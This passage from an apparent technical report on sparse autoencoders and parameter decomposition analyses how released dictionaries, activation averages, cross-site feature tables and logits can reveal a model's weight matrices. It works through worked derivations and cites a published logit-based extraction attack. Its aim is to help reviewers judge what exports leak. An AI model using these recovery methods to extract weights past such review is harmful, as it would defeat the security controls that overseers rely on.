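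The text also affects how an SAE divides up the patterns it does find. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no feature fires only when some other feature is also firing. A separate feature for French that fires only alongside one for Romance languages would break this rule, which also helps explain why SAEs merge such features. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the conditions on the text they trained on, and increasingly fail them as the test text becomes less like the training text. The dictionary's columns are therefore adapted to which concepts occur together in the training text.

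One possible way to remove this dependence is to train SAEs on the model's own writing. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model generate text from only a start-of-text token and trained SAEs on the result. They expected SAEs to agree better across seeds on this text than on text unlike the model's training data. The results for Pythia-2.8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, matched this expectation. SAEs trained with two different seeds shared 29% of their features on the model's own text, and between 13% and 22% on three instruction datasets. For Pythia-1.4B, the differences were negligible for two of the three datasets.

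In all five models that Cho and colleagues tested, dictionaries trained with two different seeds shared more features when the training text was the Pile, a web collection, than when it was text the model had generated. FineWeb, another web collection, also led to more sharing in four of the five. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was not varied enough. All these figures measure agreement between two seeds on the same text, so they do not show how much a dictionary changes when the text does.

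The sharing rates also depend heavily on how the SAEs were trained and compared, so no single percentage describes how strongly dictionaries depend on the seed. For Llama-3.1-8B with 16,384 features, Cho and colleagues report sharing rates between 9% and 11%, while Delisle and Tan report 66%. The two groups used different layers, texts and learning rates, and Cho and colleagues counted all features instead of only live ones.

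Two dictionaries trained on different text can differ in most of their columns even when the model's weights are the same. Some of those differences may be informative, because different text leads the model to use different weights. A dictionary trained on chat data and one trained on web text could together constrain more of the model than either does alone.

### Separating weights, seed and text

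The seed experiments identify columns that another SAE run on the same weights and text would probably not reproduce. The text experiments show that a dictionary covers only the activity its training text produces. Neither changes the model's weights, so neither can show how different weights would change a column. The random-transformer experiment does change the weights, but it compares scores and firing patterns instead of columns.

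A more direct experiment would keep the text and the seed fixed, alter a small part of the model, and measure which columns change. Replacing the whole model would be less useful because separately trained models can have different coordinate systems. Their columns may then have cosine similarities near zero even if the models compute similar things.

Even this experiment would not measure how many bits the dictionary holds about the weights, because the columns can move without the model's outputs changing, and vice versa. Measuring bits would require a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and none of these studies attempts that.

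## Comparisons of dictionaries with known weights

With an open model, a researcher can multiply the dictionary by the weights to check directly whether they align. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this with published SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their comparison uses only the parameters of the SAE and the model, so it needs no text.

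### Feature directions and token vectors

Liu and Deng compare each feature's encoder direction, written e_i here, with the embedding matrix, and its decoder direction d_i with the unembedding matrix. For a token v,

input score = e_i · (embedding vector of v)

output score = norm(d_i) · (unembedding vector of v)

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last matrix. A high input score means that token v tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means that the feature raises v's logit. Apart from the rescaling, the output scores are the feature's entries in the token-effect table.

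For one feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the ten tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group like this one, and they use three criteria to decide:

- The top ten tokens have similar spellings. For example, "http" and "https" differ by one letter in five, which gives a similarity of 0.8.
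- The embedding vectors of the top ten tokens have a high average cosine with one another.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens, once converted to proportions, have low entropy, so a few tokens dominate.

None of these measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer and applied it to every layer. For the output scores, that layer is two thirds of the way through the model. On those scores, an average of 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three criteria.

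These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. At the layer whose medians set the thresholds, half of the features pass each criterion by definition, so 12.5% would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and 50% would if the same features passed each one. When Liu and Deng moved the thresholds from the median to the 25th percentile, the average for Gemma-2-9B rose to 50.5%, and at the 75th percentile it fell to 10.0%. The pattern across layers changed much less.

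A feature can also pass without pointing along any token's vector. Gemma-2-9B has a width of 3,584 and about 256,000 tokens. If its token vectors were random directions, the closest one would typically have a cosine of about 0.07 with a given column. A column with a cosine of 0.3 to the vector for "ice" could therefore easily have "ice" at the top of its list, although only 9% of the column's squared length would lie along that vector. Even if every passing feature matched a different token exactly, a dictionary with 16,384 features would cover only about 4,200 tokens, or 1.6% of the vocabulary.

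### How the match changes with depth

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The model's pass rate is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end, whether Liu and Deng use the input scores or the output scores.

Llama-3.1-8B has two separate matrices, and the two kinds of score give opposite results. The pass rate for output scores starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The rate for input scores starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. (The entropy criterion is weak for input scores. In all three models its threshold is within 0.01 of the value for 100 equal scores, so it separates features by tiny differences.)

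In Llama, the clearest match is therefore between the encoder and the embedding matrix for early-layer dictionaries, and between the decoder and the unembedding matrix for late-layer ones. Someone with only D for an early layer would miss much of the match with the embedding matrix, because the encoder direction e_i and the decoder direction d_i are quite different in the Llama SAEs. The two directions are closer in the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, where their average cosine is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones.

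The match with Llama's unembedding matrix comes from the language model's training, which fits early and late weights to each other. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that weights after the site cannot affect the dictionary. If someone shuffled the rows of that matrix, so that every token got another token's vector, the activations on the same text would stay the same, and so would the dictionary. But each feature's top tokens would become a random mixture, and hardly any feature would pass the spelling test.

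### Removing features to test the match

To check that the output scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng removed features from running models. They tested up to 100 semantic features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they found a prompt on which it fires strongly, set the feature to zero, and measured how far the logit of its top token moved. They then did the same with a non-semantic feature that fires at the same position and has a column of nearly the same length.

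Removing the semantic feature moved the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched feature. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. The semantic feature peaks on each prompt, and the matching controls for column length but not for how strongly the feature fires, so removing the semantic feature may subtract a larger vector. Still, the gap is at least tenfold at every layer, which makes it hard to dismiss the match as an accident of the scoring.

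### Feature directions and the next layer's attention

The third comparison uses W_Q and W_K from the layer after the SAE. For a head of size s, Liu and Deng calculate how strongly a token with feature i would attend to a token with feature j:

score(i, j) = (W_Q norm(d_i)) · (W_K norm(d_j)) / √s

Here norm is the rescaling before attention. They then simulate how feature i would distribute its attention over all the features in the dictionary. Feature i is a "query specialist" if ten features receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. Query specialists make up 39.5% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. "Key hubs", which receive on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to them most, are much rarer, at 2.9%, 6.2% and 0.9% in the same three models.

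Removing these features changed the attention in the predicted head far more than removing matched features. The median ratio ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists, depending on the layer, and from 9 to 37 for key hubs.

In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls in a two-layer cycle. Gemma 2's attention follows the same cycle, alternating between nearby tokens and the whole context, and Liu and Deng conclude that an SAE's properties follow its model's architecture. But the calculation includes W_Q and W_K, and those matrices alone could produce the cycle even if the dictionaries of neighboring layers were almost identical.

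All three comparisons depend on the weights in this way. Without the unembedding matrix, nobody can calculate which quarter of the columns pass the test, or which tokens they favor. Exporting the scores along with D reveals much more, because each score gives an equation for the unembedding matrix.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

A column of D is one direction, whereas a weight matrix connects directions in its input to directions in its output. Parameter decomposition splits a matrix into parts that each make one such connection:

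W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, part c reads the strength v_c · x and writes that multiple of u_c.

A matrix has many such decompositions. For example, [1 0; 0 1] is the sum of one part that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part with u = v = (1, 1)/√2 and a part with u = v = (1, −1)/√2. Both sums are exact, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either. If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs only one part per input and the second needs two. The reverse is true if the inputs lie along the diagonals.

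*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its training has three aims: the parts should add up to the model's weights, as few parts as possible should be needed to reproduce the output on any input, and each part should be simple. The method needs the true weights because training penalizes the squared difference between them and the sum of the parts. Each part is as large as the whole model, and the experiments covered only toy models.

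Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller by using rank-one matrices. Their method trains small networks to predict how far each part can shrink on a given input without changing the output, and tests the predictions by shrinking parts at random. They tried it on two toy models, one that represents 5 features in 2 dimensions and one that represents 40 features in 10. Each feature has its own column in these models' weight matrices, so the correct parts are known. The parts matched the columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were on average within 1% of the columns' lengths.

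That is far closer than the match between two SAEs with different seeds, but the weights were the training target, so it doesn't show what a dictionary reveals. Even with the weights available, two methods can give different results. In another toy model, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split W_out into 100 parts, roughly one per function, whereas SPD found a single block of 50 parts that act together. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because its user had to choose the number of active parts in advance and chose badly.

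### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting the 28 million weights outside its embeddings into 38,912 parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD. It shrinks supposedly unneeded parts at random, and it also searches for the combination of changes that does the most damage and trains the parts to withstand it.

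Only about 10,000 of the parts were used, and an average token needed 205 of them. The original model had a next-token loss of 2.71. Replacing its matrices with the sum of all the parts gave a loss of 2.72, and using only the parts the method marked as needed for each token gave 2.94. The full set of parts is therefore a working copy of the decomposed matrices, and a reviewer should treat a request to export it as a request to export the weights. The parts contain at least 60 million numbers, more than twice as many as the matrices they add up to.

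The number of parts in use depends less on the researcher's choices than the size of a dictionary does. Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available, and the number in use did not grow with the number available. Transcoders, by contrast, kept splitting broad features into narrower ones when given more features. VPD discourages such splitting by requiring each part to be harmless when it is switched on for an input where it isn't needed. If several narrow parts did the same job, switching them on together would make the output too large.

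The protection against damaging combinations is limited. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the model's predictions had moved by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but results like these leave some doubt about whether the parts are the ones the model really uses.

### Using activations to choose a decomposition

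*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) begins with the limitation that finding a feature in the activations with an SAE does not directly show which weights create, use or transform it. For example, if the residual stream contains (2, 0), the dictionary would have the same column whether one layer wrote all of it or two layers wrote (1, 0) each.

The weights have the opposite limitation, since they do not settle which of their many decompositions fits the way the model uses them. Cao and colleagues use activations to narrow the choice. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a matrix decomposition together. An encoder turns a residual-stream activation r into a code c with about 32 active features. As in any SAE, the code has to rebuild r. It also controls the parts of the matrix, because part i is on when feature i is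 active and off otherwise. If s_i is 1 for on and 0 for off, the loss is

L = ‖Wx − Σ_i s_i (v_i · x) u_i‖² + ‖r − Dc‖²

where x is the input to W. (The formula leaves out scaling factors, biases and a small term that revives dead features.) The first term makes the active parts reproduce the matrix's output, and the second makes the shared features describe the residual stream. Each feature thus comes with a part that describes what the matrix does when the feature is present.

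ASPD requires only that the parts that are on for a given input together produce the right output, and only for inputs that occur, whereas the earlier methods require all the parts to add up to W. The loss uses W only through its outputs, so ASPD could be trained from a file of inputs and their matching outputs, as a transcoder can. Such a file reveals far more about W than a dictionary does, because it pairs each input with its output. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD in which the second term disappears and v_i also serves as the encoder direction.

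### Tests on three matrices

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with a transcoder and with VPD on one matrix from each of three models: W_in at layer 0 of GPT-2 small, W_out at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and W_O at layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. For the Qwen matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, they used 36,864 parts with about 302 million numbers in total.

The table shows three of their tests. In the intruder test, a language model is given four passages on which a part is active and one passage from a different part, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. The matching test pairs each part with the feature it affects most in a separate SAE, trained on the matrix's output. A language model rates from 1 to 3 how similar their contexts are, and the score is how much the rating exceeds that for random pairs. The editing test subtracts from W the parts that most affect one SAE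 feature, and measures what share of the resulting change falls on that feature. The score is this share divided by the share from subtracting random parts.

| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Matching | ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
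| Matching | Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Matching | VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Editing | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did little better than chance on the two larger models. Ignoring tokens on which a part had only slight importance, as Braun and colleagues recommend, raised its intruder score on GPT-2 to 0.53, but the scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed at 0.22 and 0.26. Cao and colleagues attribute much of ASPD's advantage to training on the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions, but this can't be the whole explanation. Adding the same training term to VPD raised its intruder scores only to 0.43 on GPT-2, 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen.

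The editing ratios also make the edits seem better targeted than they were. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, but only about 5% of the change fell on the chosen feature, and the rest fell elsewhere in the dictionary. None of the three tests measures how close the parts come to W, so good scores would not show that someone could rebuild W from the parts.

### Tracing a feature through the weights

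Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 parts. They studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified which attention heads matter for this task. One of these heads attends from the second "John" to the word that followed the first one. They suppressed this pattern by removing one part of W_Q that acts on names and one part of W_K that acts on words after names. But the decomposition had no part specific to "Mary", and they suggest that some mechanisms may need finer parts.

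Another example is in the MLP at layer 7, where one part of W_in acts on mentions of NBC, ABC and Fox, and is strongly connected to a part of W_out that writes a more general direction for news. An SAE could contain both directions without showing that this layer turns one into the other. Cao and colleagues found the connection by checking whether the two parts act on the same tokens, and whether the direction the first part writes lines up with the direction the second part reads. These two directions come from decomposing the layer's weights, and neither is a column of a residual-stream dictionary.

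## What activation statistics add: derivations for linear maps

Anyone who can record a matrix's inputs together with its outputs can work out the matrix. A researcher who wants to take a dictionary out of an enclave may ask only for averages over many tokens. How much these averages reveal about the matrix depends mainly on whether they connect its inputs to its outputs. The three results below are derived algebraically from y = Wx, not from attacks on real models.

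### Two sites with one matrix between them

Attention has such a pair of sites on either side of W_O. Let x be the joined outputs of a layer's attention heads, and let y = W_O x. The SAEs in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and the attention SAEs in the *Gemma Scope* suites are trained on x. Wang and colleagues evaluated Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B whose attention SAEs are trained on y. In that model x and y both have 4,096 coordinates, so W_O is square and has 16.8 million weights.

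Llama adds y directly to the residual stream, but Gemma models rescale it first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists the steps in Gemma 3 as rescaling, attention, a second rescaling, and then addition to the stream. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes rescaling before and after attention. The second rescaling comes after W_O, so y = W_O x still holds, but someone who records only what is added to the residual stream gets a rescaled version of y.

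A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to illustrate each result:

W = [2 1; 0 1].

Suppose the second-moment matrix of the inputs, C_xx, is [1 0; 0 1]. Then the average square of each input coordinate is 1, and the average product of the two coordinates is 0.

### Derivation 1: separate second moments

Suppose a release contains C_xx, the average of xxᵀ, and C_yy, the average of yyᵀ, but nothing that links inputs to outputs. Substituting y = Wx gives

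C_yy = W C_xx Wᵀ.

Any other matrix that satisfies this equation would have produced the same release. To find them all, take S, the symmetric square root of C_xx, so that SS = C_xx. The equation becomes (WS)(WS)ᵀ = C_yy. If W is square and both W and C_xx are invertible, the solutions are exactly

W′ = W S Q S⁻¹,

where Q is any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Q drops out of C_yy because QQᵀ is the identity.

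An orthogonal d × d matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so the release leaves almost half of W undetermined. At d = 5,376, the width of Gemma 3 27B, that is 14.4 million of a square matrix's 28.9 million entries. The model's actual W_O is 5,376 × 4,096, and the same argument leaves 8.4 million of its 22.0 million weights undetermined. For Llama-3.1-8B, it leaves 8.4 million of 16.8 million.

In the example, S is the identity, so W′ = WQ, and C_yy = [5 1; 1 1]. The matrix

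[7 1; 1 3]/√10 ≈ [2.21 0.32; 0.32 0.95]

gives exactly the same C_yy. It is W multiplied by a rotation of about 18 degrees. But W sends the input (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the rotated matrix sends it to about (0.32, 0.95).

The same ambiguity arises in whitening, a statistical method that transforms data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data, and compares five standard ways to choose one. One of these keeps the output as close as possible to the input. In the 2 × 2 example, that rule would choose the wrong matrix, because the average squared distance between x and y is 2 for W but 1.68 for the rotated matrix. Such rules are useful when any whitening matrix will do, but there is no reason to expect training to follow them.

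Adding the means of x and y helps little. If the layer has no bias, the mean of y must equal W times the mean of x, which removes at most 5,375 of the 14.4 million free numbers. If the bias is unknown, the means remove none, because every candidate for W fits them with some choice of bias.

The full distribution of y can reveal much more than its second moments. Independent component analysis (ICA) is used to estimate both W and x from the mixtures y = Wx alone. If the coordinates of x are independent and non-Gaussian, y determines W up to the order, sign and scale of its columns (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*). Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data, which leaves only an orthogonal matrix to find, and then use the shape of the distribution to find it.

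Suppose that each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. W then produces the outputs (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), and the rotated matrix produces none of these. If the inputs were Gaussian instead, both matrices would give the same distribution of outputs.

The strengths of SAE features are far from Gaussian, so a dictionary for y can contain directions that C_yy does not determine. But the basic ICA theorem assumes that features are independent and equal in number to the coordinates, and features in language models are dependent and outnumber the coordinates. Recovery may still succeed, since Hyvärinen notes that ICA often works quite well even when the components are far from independent.

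### Derivation 2: joint second moments

Now suppose the release also contains C_yx, the average of yxᵀ, where x and y come from the same token. Substituting y = Wx gives C_yx = W C_xx, and therefore

W = C_yx C_xx⁻¹.

This is the formula for least-squares regression of y on x. Kessy and colleagues use the same average to distinguish between whitening matrices, because it depends on the rotation, which the separate second moments do not determine. In the example, C_xx is the identity, so C_yx equals W. The rotated matrix would have given [2.21 0.32; 0.32 0.95] instead.

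If the inputs do not fill the whole space, C_xx has no inverse. Its pseudo-inverse, which inverts C_xx only on the support, still gives a matrix that agrees with W on every input in the support.

The averages need only a little text. Because y = Wx holds for every token, C_yx = W C_xx holds exactly for any sample, provided both averages use the same tokens. For Llama's W_O, 4,096 tokens with linearly independent head outputs would be enough, and a few pages of text contain that many.

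### Joint moments from two dictionaries

A release can supply C_yx without listing it. Suppose one SAE describes x with decoder D_x and code c, and another describes y with decoder D_y and code e:

x ≈ D_x c and y ≈ D_y e.

(Each decoder's bias counts here as one more column, whose feature always has strength 1.) Then

C_xx ≈ D_x K_cc D_xᵀ and C_yx ≈ D_y K_ec D_xᵀ,

where K_cc is the average of ccᵀ and K_ec is the average of ecᵀ. Each entry of K_ec is the average product of an output feature's strength and an input feature's strength on the same token. Researchers who study how one feature leads to another have good reason to want such a table. Cao and colleagues average a similar product when they look for connections between parts of weight matrices.

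To see this in the example, suppose x is (√2, 0) on half of the tokens and (0, √2) on the other half, which makes C_xx the identity. Then y is (2√2, 0) or (√2, √2). Let the input dictionary have the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output dictionary the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. On half of the tokens, the first input feature fires with strength √2 and the first output feature with strength 2√2, so their average product is 2. On the other half, the second features fire with strengths √2 and 2, so their average product is √2. No other input feature and output feature fire together. The two decoders and the table then give

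D_y K_ec D_xᵀ = [1 1/√2; 0 1/√2] [2 0; 0 √2] = [2 1; 0 1].

Firing rates alone could not have identified W. Each of the four features fires on half of the tokens, and the rates would be the same if the first input feature fired with the second output feature and the second input feature with the first output feature. The matrix would then be [1 2; 1 0], which is W with its columns swapped. A separate co-firing table for each dictionary would not reveal the swap either.

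A reviewer should therefore check whether any table pairs features from different sites. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features each, such a table has 268 million entries, sixteen times the number of weights in Llama's W_O.

### Derivation 3: matched directions

Directions can reveal W even without any averages of feature strengths. Multiplying an activation by W turns each feature direction u into Wu without changing the strengths, so in the ideal case the SAE on y has a column v along Wu for every column u of the SAE on x. Suppose someone knows which columns belong together. SAE columns usually have length one, so each match gives only

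W u_i = α_i v_i,

with an unknown factor α_i.

Take d matches with linearly independent input directions. They determine everything about W except the d factors. One further match settles the factors up to a common scale. Write its input direction as p₁u₁ + … + p_d u_d and its output direction as q₁v₁ + … + q_d v_d. Because W is linear,

p_i α_i = α_{d+1} q_i for every i.

If no p_i is zero, each α_i is a known multiple of α_{d+1}, so only one overall scale remains unknown. For every p_i to be nonzero, the input directions must be in general position, meaning that any d of the d + 1 are linearly independent. Each match gives d − 1 conditions, so the d + 1 matches give (d + 1)(d − 1) = d² − 1, one fewer than the number of entries in W. Photo software uses the case d = 3, where four matched points, no three on a line, determine how one picture of a flat surface maps onto another.

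In the example, W sends (1, 0) to a vector along (1, 0), and (0, 1) to a vector along (1, 1). Any matrix that does both has the form [a b; 0 b]. In the third match, (1, 1) goes to a vector along (3, 1). The matrix sends (1, 1) to (a + b, b), so a + b = 3b and a = 2b. The matrix is therefore b·[2 1; 0 1], which is W up to scale. The rotated matrix fails the first match, because it sends (1, 0) to a vector along (7, 1).

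Separate second moments can replace the last match. With only the first two matches, C_yy would be [a² + b² b²; b² b²]. Setting this equal to [5 1; 1 1] gives a = 2 and b = 1 if both factors are positive, which they are when features keep their positive strengths. The same method works in any dimension, so two releases that cannot determine W alone can determine it together.

| Release | Free numbers in a square W | At d = 5,376 |
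|---|---|---|
| Separate second moments | d(d − 1)/2 | 14,448,000 |
| Separate second moments and non-zero means, no bias | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 | 14,442,625 |
| d matched directions | d | 5,376 |
| d + 1 matched directions | 1 | 1 |
| d matched directions and separate second moments | 0 | 0 |
| Joint second moments | 0 | 0 |

Llama's W_O would need 4,097 matches, and a dictionary with 16,384 features has about four times as many columns. Finding which columns match is the hard part. When McDougall and colleagues set up SAEs that span several layers, they match features from different layers by comparing their directions. That makes sense within the residual stream, where every layer uses the same coordinates, although they still list matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem. Comparing directions does not work across W_O, because x and y have different coordinates and W_O is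 the unknown map between them.

Firing patterns can also help match features across sites. In the ideal case, matched features fire on exactly the same tokens, so a table of how often each cross-site pair fires together would be enough to identify the matches. Even firing rates could help if they were exact counts over the same text and few features shared a count. Real SAEs are far from this ideal, since even two SAEs trained on the same site often learn different columns.

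### How errors affect the recovered matrix

When someone estimates W from codes, the SAEs' reconstructions x̂ and ŷ take the place of the true activations. Let ε = x − x̂ and η = y − ŷ be the errors, and let E[·] stand for an average over tokens. Substituting these into the regression formula gives the estimate

Ŵ = W + (W E[εx̂ᵀ] − E[ηx̂ᵀ]) E[x̂x̂ᵀ]⁻¹.

The first error term, W E[εx̂ᵀ], can be close to zero even if the input SAE's reconstruction errors are large. If the errors were correlated with the strength of some feature, training could reduce them by adjusting that feature's column or strength, so it pushes the correlation towards zero. SAEs trained with a penalty on total feature strength are an exception, because the penalty makes them underestimate the strengths.

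The second error term is more harmful, because nothing in training stops the output SAE's errors from depending on the input. Suppose the output dictionary in the example had only the column (1, 0). It would reconstruct (√2, √2) as (√2, 0), and the estimate of W would be [2 1; 0 0]. The whole second row would be lost, even though the dictionary would miss only one sixth of the squared length of y, or about 17%. The standard SAEs of Nelson and colleagues missed roughly the same share on Pythia-160M.

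Random noise in the recorded inputs shrinks the estimate instead. If someone adds independent noise of variance 0.25 to each coordinate of x, C_xx becomes 1.25 times the identity, while C_yx stays the same on average. The estimate is then 80% of W. A receiver who knows the noise variance can subtract it from C_xx and undo the shrinkage, so such noise protects the weights poorly once the averages cover many tokens.

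**Small eigenvalues.** The eigenvalues of C_xx are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The formula divides by them, which magnifies errors along directions with little variance. Suppose the map is [2 1; 0 1] and C_xx is [1 0; 0 0.01], so C_yx is [2 0.01; 0 0.01]. Adding an error of 0.01 to the top right entry of C_yx would change the estimate of the map to [2 2; 0 1]. A direction with 1% of the largest standard deviation has 0.01% of the largest variance, so the formula magnifies errors along it 10,000 times as much as errors along the strongest direction.

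*Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) describes two remedies for the same problem in image processing. One adds a small constant to every eigenvalue, and the other keeps only the largest eigenvalues. In this example, adding 0.01 turns the faulty estimate into about [1.98 1; 0 0.5]. The top right entry happens to be correct again, but the bottom right entry is half its true value. The constant prevents errors from growing without limit, but it shrinks the true weights along weak directions.

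Someone who wants a working copy may not need every direction. Wang and colleagues removed the attention output of Llama's middle layer, then restored it one principal direction at a time, strongest first. Restoring 39.1% of the directions recovered more than 99% of the lost performance. For MLP outputs, the same recovery took 95.3% of the directions. However, these are directions of y, and the regression formula divides by the eigenvalues of x, so the result does not show how accurately W_O can be estimated.

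If the map includes a bias, so that y = Wx + b, regression without a constant term gives the wrong matrix whenever the inputs have a non-zero mean. With C_xx equal to the identity, a mean input of (0.5, 0) and b = (1, 0), the estimate would be [2.5 1; 0 1]. Subtracting the means of x and y before the regression removes the error, and b is then the mean of y minus W times the mean of x. Someone who receives the joint moments without the means cannot make this correction.

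**Wrong matches.** With exactly d + 1 matched directions, a single wrong match can make the recovered matrix wrong. If (1, 1) is matched to a feature along (2, 1) instead of (3, 1), the conditions give a = b, and the recovered matrix is a multiple of [1 1; 0 1]. Even when the match is correct, a small error in the measured output direction can cause a similar mistake if some p_i is close to zero. For the input direction (1, 0.01), the true output lies along (2.01, 0.01). Measuring it as (2.01, 0.02) would again make a and b nearly equal.

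Extra matches help because wrong ones usually conflict with the rest. But drawing random sets of 4,097 matches until one contains no mistakes is impractical. If 99% of the matches are right, the chance that all the matches in a set are right is about 10⁻¹⁸. A practical method would have to detect and discard wrong matches while it fits the matrix.

### Normalisation and other non-linear steps

In Gemma models, the attention output that reaches the residual stream is

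ỹ = g ⊙ y / rms(y),

where rms(y) is the root mean square of the coordinates of y, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain from the vector g. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives the corresponding expression for Gemma 2. Since rms(y) differs from token to token, ỹ is not a linear function of x.

This breaks the regression formula. If the gains are all 1, the example's two outputs, (2√2, 0) and (√2, √2), become (√2, 0) and (1, 1). Regression then gives about [1 0.71; 0 0.71], whose columns have the right directions but the wrong relative lengths. On real data, where many features fire at once, the directions would usually be wrong too.

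Normalization affects matched directions less, because dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction. With gains of 1, (1, 1) still goes to a vector along (3, 1), and three matches still give W up to scale. If the gains differ, the matches give W with each row multiplied by its gain. The unknown scale of W_O also no longer matters, since doubling W_O doubles both y and rms(y) and leaves ỹ unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero).

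Someone with activations from all the sites that McDougall and colleagues use in *Gemma Scope 2* could calculate ỹ, although no single site gives it directly. The residual stream after a layer is the stream before it plus ỹ plus the rescaled MLP output, and the suite covers every term except ỹ. Subtraction gives ỹ up to rounding if the activations are the true ones, but using reconstructions adds the errors of three SAEs, which could easily swamp ỹ if the attention output is small compared with the stream.

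Regressing the whole residual stream on x without first doing the subtraction would give the wrong matrix, even in a model that lacks the second rescaling. The heads compute x from the stream, so the two are correlated for reasons unrelated to W_O.

Most other pairs of sites have a non-linear step between them. Across an MLP, regression gives only the best linear approximation of the layer. Attention is easier because only the proportions and the rescaling make it non-linear, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* treats it as linear once both are frozen. If a release included the attention proportions, someone with the rescaled inputs could calculate the weighted average that each head receives. Regressing a head's output on that average would give that head's block of W_V. In three of the five Gemma 4 models, the global attention layers reuse their keys as values,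 so recovering W_V in those layers would also reveal W_K.

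## Recovery from logits and from tables of feature effects

The unembedding matrix, W_U, is another linear map, and its outputs are the logits. Some companies used to expose logits to customers. In 2024 two research groups showed that logits alone determine most of this matrix. Someone who also has a dictionary can determine the rest, most easily from a token-effect table.

### The last matrix from logits

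The logits are W_U x, where x is the final activation. W_U has one row for each of the V vocabulary tokens and one column for each of the d coordinates of x. Every logit vector therefore lies in the d-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of W_U, which is a small part of the V-dimensional logit space because V is much larger than d.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact twice. They put more than d logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q and found the width by counting the singular values clearly above rounding error. They then factored Q. Since Q = W_U X, where X holds the unknown final activations, this gave them W_U G, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix.

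The table shows their results for open models. To measure the error, they used the true W_U to find the best G, so the last column shows how well they recovered the matrix apart from G.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
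| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

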